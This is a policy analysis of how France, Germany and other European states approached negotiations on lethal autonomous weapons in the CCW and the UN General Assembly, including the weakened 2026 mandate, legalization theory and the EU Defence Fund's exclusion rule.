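The United States wanted the process to continue without leading to new law. Løvold reports that both it and Russia preferred open-ended discussions, with voluntary guidelines as the result. In September, the American delegation had asked for a mandate of several years, with more sessions, subgroups on specific legal and technical issues, and voluntary exchanges about how each state applies existing law. Much of this work would be useful, and some of it resembles the transparency measures and expert committee that France and Germany proposed in 2017.

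The review conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia began by blocking the agenda. A clear majority still supported a protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted one within a year. The text then weakened step by step. The most detailed account is Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, in the newsletter of Lex International, an advocacy group that criticised the outcome.

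| Stage | What the draft mandate contained |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol; then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol"; then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
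| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had not instructed the delegation to accept any negotiations. The other delegations gave way, and the conference decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028.

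Reactions differed mainly in how much people valued having any process at all. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the agreement a "significant achievement" while conceding that others might see the glass as half empty. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) adds Israel to the United States and Russia as governments whose opposition weakened it.

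The new mandate has some value for supporters of a treaty. It has an end date and calls for an instrument, whereas the GGE had been asked only for elements of one. It doesn't rule out a protocol, but any party can still block one, and states that want guidelines can now say they are carrying out the mandate as written.

The draft from 2 a.m. on Saturday is the most informative for judging France and Germany. It called for negotiations within the CCW on an instrument containing prohibitions and restrictions, and left its legal force undecided, which is almost exactly what the two governments had signed in September 2025. The states that wanted a protocol had retreated to the Franco-German position, and Russia rejected that too. France and Germany therefore ended up with less than they had publicly supported, though the question of legal force stayed open, as it had in every text they signed.

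One newsletter reported that Britain, France and Germany backed negotiations at the conference without settling the instrument's legal status. This fits the joint statements for France and Germany, and also France's remarks in September. It would be a new step for Britain, which stayed out of the 2025 statement and in September 2026 asked only for a new mandate with broad support, without mentioning negotiations. States bargained over the final text in closed meetings, so the public transcripts from September don't show what any of the three said there.

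### A real shift, or support that costs little?

A cynical explanation is that a government that expects a veto can support negotiations without changing its procurement plans, and somebody else will take the blame when they fail. Diplomats in Geneva knew that the United States and Russia disliked new rules and could veto them. In 2025 Article 36 already thought it "bordering on likely" that somebody would block negotiations or insist on something weaker than a legal instrument.

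Supporting negotiations was also popular. Løvold cites a survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks. The survey found that 94 per cent of British respondents favoured a treaty on AI weapons, with similarly strong support in France and Germany. The French and German governments did little to lead the push for negotiations, and other states drafted the calls for a protocol. Automated Decision Research's list of the 26 countries that spoke most often at the GGE's March 2026 session includes France but not Germany.

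This explanation does not account for why France and Germany did not support the protocol too. Doing so would have pleased their voters and campaigners even more, and the same veto would have protected them from the result. Instead they kept to the words "an instrument". They presumably chose their words so carefully because they thought somebody might hold them to those words later, so their declared readiness to negotiate is probably at least partly sincere.

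France and Germany may have held back for a different reason, such as avoiding a quarrel with Washington. If so, signing the 2025 statement risked the same quarrel, since it asked for negotiations that the United States did not want. Britain's refusal to sign also suggests that signing carried a risk.

The shift looks real but limited. France and Germany became willing to negotiate and came to accept that some weapons should be off limits, but there is little evidence that they became willing to accept binding limits themselves. They might join a protocol that the United States and Russia had also accepted, but neither of those two countries was close to accepting one, so this was not tested. The record so far is decent evidence that France and Germany would join negotiations on frontier AI, and much weaker evidence that they would accept a resulting treaty.

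A process that no single state can veto would be a better test of France and Germany. In den Bosch warned in March 2026 that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if CCW states could not agree, as Le Poidevin reported for Reuters. After the November conference, Løvold concluded that states serious about binding rules would have to look elsewhere. An Article 8 conference would be the easier choice for France and Germany, because it would stay within the CCW and they had listed it as an option themselves. A separate treaty would be harder, because it could bind them but not Russia or the United States. None of the statements France and Germany have signed since 2021 commits them to take part in one.

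## How much would their proposals have bound them?

A government can give up more by joining a declaration that asks for expensive changes than by joining a treaty that requires only what it already does. The papers that France and Germany supported between 2021 and 2024 are detailed enough to estimate how much they would have constrained the two countries if other states had accepted them. The papers would have changed little at the time, though some of their rules could have mattered more later.

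### Obligation, precision, delegation and depth

Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, separate three features of an international rule. Obligation means that the rule legally binds states, so that others can hold them responsible for breaking it. Precision means that the rule makes clear what conduct it requires or forbids. Delegation means that states have given a third party, such as a court, the authority to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes or make further rules. Each is a matter of degree, and a rule can have a lot of one and little of another, as some of their examples show:

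| Agreement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization rules on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests | High | Fairly high | Almost none |
| 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer | High | Low | Low |
| 1975 Helsinki Final Act on European security | None | Moderate | Little |

A binding treaty can be weaker than it looks. Abbott and colleagues point out that most arms control agreements let a member withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Vague wording also weakens a rule when no court can interpret it, because the governments that the rule should restrain then decide what it means. But a precise rule isn't always stricter. Drivers who normally do 50 miles per hour may slow down for a sign that says "drive slowly", but a limit of 55 gives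 them no reason to.

Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, argues instead that an agreement is either legally binding or it isn't, and that only its content and monitoring arrangements come in degrees. On this view, the "instrument with binding and non-binding elements" that delegates considered in November 2026 would have been a treaty with some recommendations attached.

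None of these measures shows how much a rule demands. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) uses depth for this, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. The paper tries to explain why states comply with most treaties even though hardly anyone punishes violations. It imagines a school board member who counts the mistakes at school concerts, finds that orchestras with a quarter of their former rehearsals play as accurately as those that kept them all, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments also choose which rules to accept, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break.

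A binding treaty can therefore be shallow. Raustiala's notes cite the 2002 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, which the White House said codified reductions the two presidents had already announced.

Deeper agreements need more enforcement. In an example from Downs and colleagues, two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent consider equal cuts. Each would gain by cheating while the other kept its promise, and as the cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Each side can deter the other only by threatening to raise its own tariffs again. With the values they chose, the threat of two periods of retaliation will sustain a cut of 5 per cent, but even the threat of permanent retaliation won't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent. A further difficulty with weapons is that countries can't retaliate against cheating they haven't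 noticed.

An agreement's depth is hard to measure because it depends on what states would have done without it. Downs and colleagues suggest two rough baselines, either what states were doing when they signed or what they would have done if existing trends had continued. The choice makes a large difference for autonomous weapons because few armies had them in 2021 but many were moving towards them.

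### Why governments choose soft instruments

A country that signs a treaty stakes its reputation on keeping its promise. In *Why are some international agreements informal?*, Lipson (1991) explains that governments choose informal agreements partly to avoid such a visible pledge. Informal agreements can also be reached quickly and quietly, don't need ratification, and are easier to change or abandon. Even serious matters can be settled this way, as the Cuban missile crisis was.

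Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, give another reason to choose soft rules, which applies even to governments that sincerely want to cooperate. Breaking a binding rule damages the violator's reputation and may provoke retaliation, without a matching gain for the other side. If violations are likely enough, everyone may be better off with a softer rule. They also argue that soft rules are useful when states are unsure whether a rule will suit future circumstances, because soft rules are easier to revise.

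A soft text may also attract more members, which was Rubner's argument for Germany's policy. Or a government may not want to be bound, and may even use a soft text to prevent a hard one. *Hard Vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) says the two can work against each other as well as complement each other.

These motives look alike when a government proposes a declaration, but they should lead to different conduct afterwards:

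| Reason for preferring a soft text | What the government should do later |
|---|---|
| It is quicker | Accept binding rules once there is time to negotiate and ratify them |
| The technology is uncertain | Accept binding rules as the technology becomes clearer, perhaps with a date for revising them |
| More states will join | Accept a treaty that the main powers join, and hesitate over one they reject |
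| It avoids cost | Resist binding rules whoever joins, unless they demand very little |

Speed explains little here, because the talks have lasted more than a decade. Uncertainty was a plausible reason not to ask for a binding protocol in 2017, when France said that these weapons belonged entirely to the future. It was less plausible by the autumn of 2026, after the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, but neither government asked for one then either.

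The remaining possible motives are concern about which states would join and concern about the burden of the rules. These are hard to tell apart, because either would lead a government to hold back from a treaty that the United States and Russia reject. The content of the proposals offers some further evidence, since a government worried only about membership could still propose demanding rules in a non-binding text. This evidence is imperfect because, as Raustiala notes, demanding rules also discourage states from joining.

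### The seven-state paper of 2022

The fullest European text from these years is the August 2022 working paper by Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden. It proposed that the CCW's parties "outlaw" fully autonomous lethal weapons "operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command" and regulate other lethal autonomous weapons.

The seven governments thought existing law already forbade the weapons they proposed to ban. Under their proposal, the parties would first recognise that weapons which nobody can use in accordance with international law are "de facto prohibited", and then that weapons completely outside human control are "therefore" unlawful. Writing the ban down would still have had some value, because other states might read the law differently, but by the seven governments' own account it would not have stopped them from doing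 anything they were free to do.

The rules for other weapons are more demanding. They follow a weapon from design to the aftermath of an attack:

- Before fielding a weapon, a state would review its legality and test whether it is reliable and predictable.
- Before a mission, people would set the objective and the types of target, along with limits on area and time that "may vary according to the situation and context".
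- During the mission, a human would have to approve any substantial change to its parameters. There should be communication links and a way to deactivate the weapon if necessary, "unless technically not feasible".
- Afterwards, the state would review how the weapon had performed, unless this was technically or operationally infeasible. It would investigate credible allegations against its own forces and prosecute suspected grave breaches "as appropriate".

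The exception for deactivation is large. Armies want autonomy partly because jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator, and nobody can remotely switch off a drone that has lost its link. A state could therefore argue that an off switch isn't feasible for the weapons that most need one.

The paper does not settle how binding its proposals would be. The recommendations its sponsors hoped for rank near the bottom of Abbott and colleagues' scale of obligation, but negotiators could have put the same clauses into a treaty.

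Some of its terms are more precise than others. "Completely outside human control" is fairly clear, mainly because so few weapons would meet the description. "Appropriate human control" and "sufficient understanding" are much vaguer, and each army would decide for itself what they required. An army with high standards might demand more of itself than it would under a fixed rule, but one that wanted to do the minimum could easily interpret the terms loosely.

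The paper would delegate no authority to an outside body. Each government would review its own weapons and investigate its own soldiers. The paper calls for mechanisms to report violations but does not provide for inspectors, an international body to receive the reports, or a court to decide whether a weapon was prohibited. The lack of delegation is less damning given that the 1963 test ban also delegated almost nothing. But other countries can detect a nuclear explosion from far away, while outsiders normally can't examine the software that determines whether a drone can extend its own search area.

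The lack of verification is consistent with a shallow commitment. If none of the seven wanted the banned weapons, they had little reason to cheat, and inspectors would have been a waste of money. A lack of verification would seriously weaken a ban on weapons that armies did want.

### What France means by "fully autonomous"

How shallow the ban was depends on what counts as fully autonomous. France gave the most careful answer, based on the work of the Comité d'éthique de la défense, an ethics committee that advises the defence minister. The committee's *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021) defines a fully autonomous weapon as one that can change its own operating rules beyond the framework people originally set, and can then compute a decision to act without a commander having assessed the situation.

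A partially autonomous weapon stays inside its framework. A commander assesses the situation and assigns the weapon tasks within a limited area and time. These tasks may include identifying, classifying, intercepting and engaging a target, so the weapon can select a target and fire without anyone approving the shot and still count as only partially autonomous. France therefore classes many of the weapons that the ICRC calls autonomous as partially autonomous.

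France's *Possible consensus recommendations* (September 2021), a working paper, brought the distinction between fully and partially autonomous weapons to Geneva. It described fully autonomous systems as acting "without any form of human supervision or dependence on a command chain", either by setting their own objectives or by changing their programme or mission without human validation. France wanted states to renounce these systems. It wanted national measures for partially autonomous weapons, which it said could bring "important operational benefits", and it left "automated systems" out of the framework.

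France's *Working Paper* (2024) defines fully autonomous systems more briefly, as those that act "without any form of human subordination". Taken literally, this would ban almost nothing, because a weapon that somebody has launched with instructions is subordinate in some form. The paper has only a few paragraphs on this subject, so the 2021 definition is probably a better guide to French policy. The 2024 paper also narrows the ban by starting with weapons that nobody can use lawfully and then saying that, for France, these "would be" the fully autonomous ones. This leaves out partially autonomous weapons that are unlawful, such as one that can't distinguish a bus from an armoured vehicle. France would presumably deal with that weapon through its national legal review.

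### Does it ban only what no army wants?

There is good evidence for this charge, and much of it comes from France. In a 2020 report on autonomous weapons, the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, said that fully autonomous lethal weapons are of no operational interest to the armed forces. Commanders want soldiers and machines to follow orders. The French government had also renounced the use of such weapons before asking other states to do so.

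The Comité d'éthique de la défense gave another reason for suspicion when it said that a so-called autonomous machine never sets its own rules, because people write its programs, including any that let it depart from its other rules. If so, a weapon that sets its own objectives may be impossible even in principle, and that part of France's 2021 definition would cover no weapon. The committee also asked that any future ban, in French or international law, exclude partially autonomous weapons as long as human command keeps its role.

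In AI for Humanity, a 2018 report for the French government, the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani warned against defining lethal autonomous weapons so narrowly that the definition would cover none of the relevant systems. He was equally worried about a definition so broad that it would threaten existing weapons. France later adopted a definition that avoids threatening existing weapons much more successfully than it avoids excluding the relevant systems.

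The French first reply that fully and partially autonomous weapons differ in kind. Unlike a weapon that stays within its orders, one that can rewrite its mission breaks the chain of command, which the committee thought would violate the French constitution and military ethics. A committee member argued in War on the Rocks that partially autonomous weapons have benefits and risks and could be acceptable under certain conditions. France's 2021 paper mentions benefits including more accurate attacks, less collateral damage and better protection for soldiers.

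France also thinks others may want weapons that its own army rejects. The committee considered it "not improbable" that a hostile state or terrorist group would use fully autonomous weapons against French troops or civilians. A ban could therefore protect France even if France gave up nothing by accepting it. But a government with that fear should want a ban that can be verified, and none of these papers proposes one. The committee advised continuing research so that France could neutralise an enemy's systems.

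In its 2024 paper, France called the CCW the only forum in which states could propose measures that all states would accept and the countries likely to develop these weapons would therefore carry out. This is a reasonable argument for staying in the CCW, but it justifies a narrow ban only if those countries would accept a narrow ban and refuse a wider one. So far, Russia has refused even a mandate that mentioned prohibitions.

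The charge is still a little too strong, because France's definition includes weapons that change their mission without human validation, and an army might well want one. A drone that found no tanks in its assigned valley could be much more useful if it could search the next one. The committee said the chain of command must explicitly approve any new framework, however urgent the situation. That reasoning applies to the drone, so the ban would cover a feature that engineers could plausibly build and officers could plausibly request.

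The rules for partially autonomous weapons could also become more constraining as weapons become more autonomous. They required little of France in 2022, because French negotiators had based their proposals on the committee's recommendations, in effect offering France's own intended practice as an international standard. But the Assemblée nationale report predicted that more autonomous lethal weapons would "without question" appear in the near future, and a government fighting a war with jammed communications might well want to drop the requirement for human approval of changes to a mission. Legal form matters more for these rules than for the ban, because a treaty would make dropping that requirement difficult, while a declaration would only make it embarrassing.

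### Three weapons under two proposals

The ICRC's proposal is a useful comparison because it has the same two-tier structure. Since May 2021, the ICRC has recommended new binding rules that would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as any designed or used to target people.

The remaining weapons would be subject to limits on the duration, area and scale of their use. Their targets should be military by nature, such as tanks or warships, and armies might have to keep the weapons away from places where civilians are present. A human should supervise them and be able to intervene or switch them off in time. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued during the November review conference, still urged states to act to preserve meaningful human control.

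In the first example, a commander sends a loitering munition to circle over ten square kilometres for two hours and attack any vehicle that matches the heat and shape of a certain type of tank. The munition selects its target without human confirmation. Under the French text it is partially autonomous, since a commander set its task and limits, and France could use it after a legal review and suitable testing. It would become fully autonomous if it could widen its search area or add a new type of target by itself.

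The ICRC's rules might also allow this munition if it were predictable, somebody supervised it and no civilians were nearby. But the ICRC would ban it outright if its operators gave it the signature of a person as a target. The French papers contain no such rule. They require people to define the types of target, but do not rule out human beings. A French commander would still have to obey the ordinary law on distinguishing soldiers from civilians, and judge whether the machine could make that distinction.

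A ship's close-in defence gun is the easy case. It detects an incoming missile and fires within seconds, too fast for a sailor to approve each burst. France might exclude it from the discussion as an automated system. The AI for Humanity report similarly said that anti-missile defences would not count as lethal autonomous weapons on a proper scale of autonomy. Even if "interception" made the gun partially autonomous, it would still be lawful. The ICRC does count it as an autonomous weapon but would permit its normal use, against missiles at sea with a crew watching. The ICRC's limits would matter if the ship left the gun in automatic mode in a crowded harbour, which the French text would leave mostly to the rules of engagement.

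The last weapon is a swarm of forty drones that divide up targets among themselves and can't be recalled after launch. The French ban probably wouldn't cover it, though many people would expect any ban on weapons outside human control to do so. A commander gave the swarm its mission, and the test is whether the drones can alter that mission. The ethics committee wanted to stop one weapon from assigning another a task beyond the original framework without approval, but drones that divide up targets within the framework would be acceptable.

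The missing recall function wouldn't by itself ban the swarm either, because the committee recommended emergency deactivation only where appropriate, and the seven-state paper excuses states when deactivation is technically infeasible. But without a communications link, nobody could approve a change of mission, so the designers would have to make sure the swarm never changed its mission. If the drones moved on to a new area after finding the first one empty, the French text would ban them.

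The ICRC's proposal would not allow the swarm, whether or not it could change its mission, because nobody could intervene or switch it off in time. The swarm might also fall under the proposal's ban on unpredictable weapons, depending on how well its users understood the way its forty drones would react to one another.

France has practical reasons to avoid the stricter rules. Its ethics committee expected partially autonomous weapons to offer advantages that included saturation attacks, control of an area and the ability to penetrate very strong defences. A swarm that keeps attacking after the enemy jams its communications could offer all three. The ICRC's proposal would rule out such attacks, while the proposals France supported would allow them.

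## Do other European governments and the EU institutions want more?

A few governments want more. In October 2026 Austria, Belgium and Ireland asked the CCW's parties to negotiate a binding protocol, a request that France and Germany did not join. Most other EU members take roughly the Franco-German position or have said less in public. The European Parliament wants a ban but doesn't conduct foreign policy. The EU has written one binding rule on these weapons, a condition on its defence funding that is in one respect stricter than what France proposed in Geneva.

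### Where the 27 governments stand

The working paper of November 2025, in which 44 states declared themselves ready to negotiate an instrument, is the easiest way to sort the members. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland listed every government they were speaking for, and 15 of the EU's 27 members are on the list. Adding the October 2026 proposal produces this map:

| What the government put its name to | EU members |
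|---|---|
| The 2025 paper and the 2026 proposal for a protocol | Austria, Belgium, Ireland |
| The 2025 paper only | Bulgaria, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Luxembourg, Portugal, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden |
| Neither | Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Greece, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Slovakia |

Austria, Belgium and Ireland made their proposal with Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. According to Løvold, it would have set up an expert group, open to all parties, to negotiate the protocol over three sessions in 2027. The proposal specified the legal form and timing but did not name any weapon to prohibit or restrict. It only required negotiators to build on the elements the GGE had agreed in September. A government could therefore support it without deciding which of its own weapons to give up.

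It still went beyond what EU members had been willing to sponsor a few years earlier. In May 2023, 14 states submitted a complete draft protocol, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. Most of the sponsors were Latin American, and none belonged to the EU.

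Austria has wanted a treaty the longest and called for a ban in 2018. At the 2025 talks, Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC argued that IHL already implies a requirement of human control and judgement, while the United States called these useful guidance but not a legal duty. If Austria is right, a treaty would spell out an obligation that already applies to every army, including those of states that never join, whereas on the American view it would create no new obligation for those states.

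Belgium used to side with France and Germany. It backed their proposal for a declaration in 2017, and in September 2026 it was still writing a paper with them on options for the next mandate. A month later it was asking for a protocol, and Løvold quotes its warning that failure to adopt a treaty mandate "would significantly weaken stakeholders' confidence" in the CCW.

NATO membership evidently doesn't stop a government from asking for binding rules. Austria and Ireland are militarily neutral, but Belgium, which also supports binding rules, belongs to NATO and hosts its headquarters. Norway, a NATO member outside the EU, also called in October for "a strong negotiation mandate for prohibitions and regulations". The size of a country's arms industry may better explain its position, since France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden all have large ones and none of them sponsored the protocol. But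 Luxembourg and Slovenia, which have little industry to protect, didn't sponsor it either.

The twelve governments that signed only the 2025 paper probably don't all agree. Automated Decision Research notes that some of the states ready to negotiate on the GGE's text have not explicitly supported a legal instrument, which implies that others have. Finland and Sweden, at least, have changed their positions considerably since 2017, when both argued, alongside the United States and Israel, that national weapon reviews were the best answer.

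### The twelve that did not sign

Absence from the 2025 paper is weak evidence of opposition. The Netherlands had a particular reason not to sign, since its ambassador was chairing the talks and signing would have meant endorsing his own draft as sufficient. The Netherlands still took a national position while chairing. That August it had joined ten other European states in the paper on the "human element", which Bruun and colleagues cite for the view that the human involvement IHL requires depends on how a weapon is used.

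Malta's absence is also misleading, because it was one of the main co-sponsors of Austria's resolution on autonomous weapons, which the General Assembly adopted a few days after the date on the working paper.

That leaves ten governments, eight of them in Central and Eastern Europe. Some of those close to Russia may not want to restrict weapons that Russia is already using, but Finland signed despite having the longest Russian border of any EU member.

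Most of these governments have not taken much part. Automated Decision Research's list of the 26 countries that spoke most often at the March 2026 session includes six EU members: Austria, France, Ireland, Italy, Spain and Sweden. All six had signed the 2025 paper. Some of the others may have declared support since then. The group's count of states ready to negotiate rose from 46 at the end of 2025 to 76 in September 2026, although a statement by the African Group accounts for part of that increase.

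Britain, which left the EU in 2020, shows that a government can want a broad definition of autonomous weapons without wanting a treaty on them. It refused to sign the 2025 statement, but in that year's talks it sided with New Zealand, Panama and Switzerland, which feared that requiring a weapon to "identify" targets, as well as select and engage them, would make the definition too narrow.

### How EU members voted at the General Assembly

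The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes all UN members, votes in the autumn, and the full Assembly normally confirms the result in December. The resolutions are not binding, but no state can veto them, so the votes show what governments will support when Russia can't block it.

Austria sponsored the first three. The committee totals below come from the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023), Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, a later report by Stop Killer Robots, and Løvold.

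| Year | Main request | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | Two days of consultations in New York | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | Complete the GGE's elements "with a view to future negotiations" | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 2026 | "Advance to negotiations on an instrument" | 163 | 5 | 9 |

The request became much stronger over the four years, but the number of supporters hardly changed. Small changes in the totals mean little, because many countries miss either the committee vote or the vote in the full Assembly. In 2024 the yes votes rose from 161 in committee to 166 in the Assembly after Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada added theirs, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*.

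No EU member voted against any of these resolutions. In the 2023 committee vote, none abstained either, and only Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against. The full Assembly adopted the 2025 resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Bruun and colleagues list one EU member, Poland, among the abstainers. The United States voted against the resolution after supporting the 2024 text. European governments did not follow, even though most of them depend on the United States for their defence.

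Of the twelve members missing from the 2025 working paper, only Poland objected enough to abstain on the resolution a few days later. Governments evidently found it easier to vote for a resolution than to sign a statement that they were ready to negotiate.

Sponsorship shows the differences among EU members more clearly than voting does. On the same day in December 2025, the Assembly adopted a second resolution, put forward by the Netherlands and South Korea, on military AI more broadly. Bruun and colleagues list every EU member except Hungary among its main sponsors, but only four EU members among those of the autonomous weapons resolution: Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Malta.

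Dutch lobbying may explain part of the difference, since governments often co-sponsor a text because a partner asks them to. But the military AI resolution's main decision was to hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, whereas the other resolution pointed towards negotiations. France and Germany co-sponsored the first but not the second, although they had just signed a paper saying they were ready to negotiate.

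### What the EU and its Parliament have asked for

The EU also speaks for its members collectively. It delivered a joint statement at the GGE's first meeting, which its diplomatic service, the EEAS, published as *EU Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2017). The EU asked the group to work on a definition and on how to ensure compliance with international law. It expected "appropriate human controls" and favoured sharing more information about weapon reviews. It also raised a less familiar concern, that somebody might remotely change a weapon's settings and so bypass the human control its designers had intended.

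The statement was very cautious about the outcome. It said the GGE's work "could pave the way" for best practices and policy guidelines, and that France and Germany had "tabled proposals in this regard", but it did not mention a treaty. The text had to suit both Austria, which would call for a ban five months later, and Britain, then still a member, which thought national reviews were enough. Guidelines were about as much as both could accept.

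The European Parliament has gone considerably further. On 12 September 2018 it voted 566 to 47, with 73 abstentions, for a resolution urging the EU and its members to work towards negotiations on a legally binding ban. It also wanted them to agree on a common position before the CCW's meeting that November. The proposed ban would have exempted systems built to defend forces and populations against fast-moving threats such as missiles.

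A second resolution, on 20 January 2021, passed by only 364 votes to 274, with 52 abstentions. It also covered AI in many other fields, including health care and the courts, which gave members more to disagree about, so the vote doesn't show that support for a ban had collapsed. Its position on weapons was also less clear. It repeated the call for a ban on "killer robots" but said that lethal autonomous weapons should be a last resort and lawful only under human control, which is closer to regulation.

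Neither resolution bound any government. Parliament has more influence when it legislates jointly with the national governments, and it has used that power on this subject through the EU budget.

### The European Defence Fund exclusion

The European Defence Fund pays for joint military research and development, with about €8 billion for 2021 to 2027. Article 10(6) of its founding regulation, Regulation 2021/697, excludes funding for the development of lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control over selection and engagement decisions" when they carry out "strikes against humans". The Fund may still support "early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes".

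This is binding law, and the member governments accepted it in the Council, where they legislate with Parliament. It is also more specific than the French proposals about which decisions matter. France would ban weapons that can escape their orders or rewrite their mission, while the Fund's rule requires that people be able to control the choice of target and the attack. A loitering munition that searches a fixed area for anybody matching the profile of a soldier could count as partially autonomous under the French text, and so be permissible, yet be ineligible for EU money if nobody could control whom it attacked.

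The wording leaves a good deal of room all the same:

- "Possibility" suggests that a weapon qualifies if its operators can control it, even if they may also choose to let it run by itself.
- The regulation doesn't define meaningful human control. An applicant could argue that setting the area, the duration and the type of target in advance is enough.
- "Strikes against humans" covers a weapon that hunts for people. It is much less clear about one that looks for tanks and kills the crews inside them.
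- The exception for countermeasures protects work on defences against an enemy's autonomous weapons, which is what France's ethics committee wanted to keep open.

The rule's biggest limitation is that it governs only the Fund's money. A government that wants an excluded weapon can still develop it from its national budget, buy it abroad or use it in war. So although the commitment is fully binding, it changes little about what governments can do. Even so, it shows that European governments will accept more than voluntary language about autonomous weapons, at least when a binding rule only removes a subsidy and doesn't restrict their armed forces.

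### Why the EU cannot commit its members

Under the Treaty on European Union, national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The Council normally decides foreign and security policy unanimously, and the treaty's exceptions for majority voting do not cover decisions with military or defence implications. Parliament can debate this policy and make recommendations, but the governments decide. The EU adopted its AI Act under a different procedure, as market legislation, and the Act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

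An EU position in favour of a treaty would need unanimity, so France or Poland could block it. Joint statements therefore can't go much beyond what the least willing member accepts, which makes them poor evidence of what other Europeans want independently of France. The rule restrains individual governments less. Austria, Belgium and Ireland didn't need anyone's permission when they joined four non-EU countries in proposing a protocol.

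The EU is only an observer in the CCW, a status it has had since the first review conference in 1995. It can speak but has no part in the consensus. Russia has repeatedly tried to limit observers' chances to speak. *CCW Operates in the Dark for Lowest Common Denominator Outcomes* (Varella and Acheson, 2023) reports that in November 2023 Russia argued that observers should speak only when a meeting was in informal mode. Russia raised the issue again a year later.

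The dispute became more serious in November 2026. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes two CCW meetings, on mines and on explosive remnants of war, that ended on 12 and 13 November without adopting an agenda. Russia would agree to proceed only if observers spoke in a single slot at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner". The slot would end if any party complained that an observer had broken this condition. The restriction would also have applied to the ICRC and campaign groups, but Russia's complaint was about the EU, which had often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine.

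Ireland, which then held the presidency of the Council, called the conditions "a prospective veto" over what observers could say. Germany and other members objected that the conditions would take powers away from the meeting's president. The United States, Britain and Panama also criticised them. The dispute continued at the review conference the following Monday, where Russia also blocked the agenda, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

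Silencing the EU would have deprived Europe of a collective voice but not of any formal power in the talks, because all 27 members are parties to the convention in their own right and any of them can withhold consent, as Russia did.

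## When have European states accepted binding arms limits, and when have they left them?

France and Germany could have had several motives for avoiding a commitment to a treaty on autonomous weapons, and their record on those weapons alone can't show which ones mattered. Comparing it with their record on other arms limits helps, because the weapons, the membership and the military situation were different each time.

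### Four explanations and what they predict

- **A taste for soft instruments.** France and Germany may simply prefer promises to treaties. They should then choose codes and declarations even where a treaty would cost them little, stay out of treaties that others write, and leave their own codes non-binding.
- **Low cost.** Governments may accept binding rules that take little away from their armed forces. They should then join bans on weapons they lack or no longer need, refuse bans on weapons they rely on, and bargain for exceptions. It shouldn't matter much who else joins.
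- **Major powers.** Governments may refuse to be bound unless the strongest military powers are bound too. They should then stay out of any treaty that the United States, Russia and China reject.
- **Threat.** Governments may accept limits in quiet times and resist them in dangerous ones. They should then join when war looks remote and leave when it looks likely, and those closest to the danger should leave first.

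States may accept limits because they have little use for the weapon, or because they don't feel threatened. These explanations overlap, since danger makes a weapon more useful, but they lead to different predictions about weapons that a threatened government still doesn't want. If only the weapon's usefulness matters, the government will stay in treaties on those weapons, but if danger makes it hostile to limits in general, it should leave some of those treaties too.

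The explanation that states accept arms limits when they have little to lose can also become circular. Once a government has given up a weapon, it is easy to say that the government never needed it. Better evidence comes from what armies planned to do with the weapon, or from the exceptions their governments demanded.

### Treaties from 1995 to 2017

The CCW's parties adopted the protocol on blinding lasers in October 1995. It forbids states to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Armies may keep range-finders and lasers that disable sensors, even if these occasionally damage somebody's eyes. France and Germany joined, as did the United States, Russia and China. Few armies had bought such weapons, so states gave up little by joining. The protocol is evidence against a general European preference for non-binding agreements, but it doesn't establish whether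 the small sacrifice or the major powers' membership mattered more.

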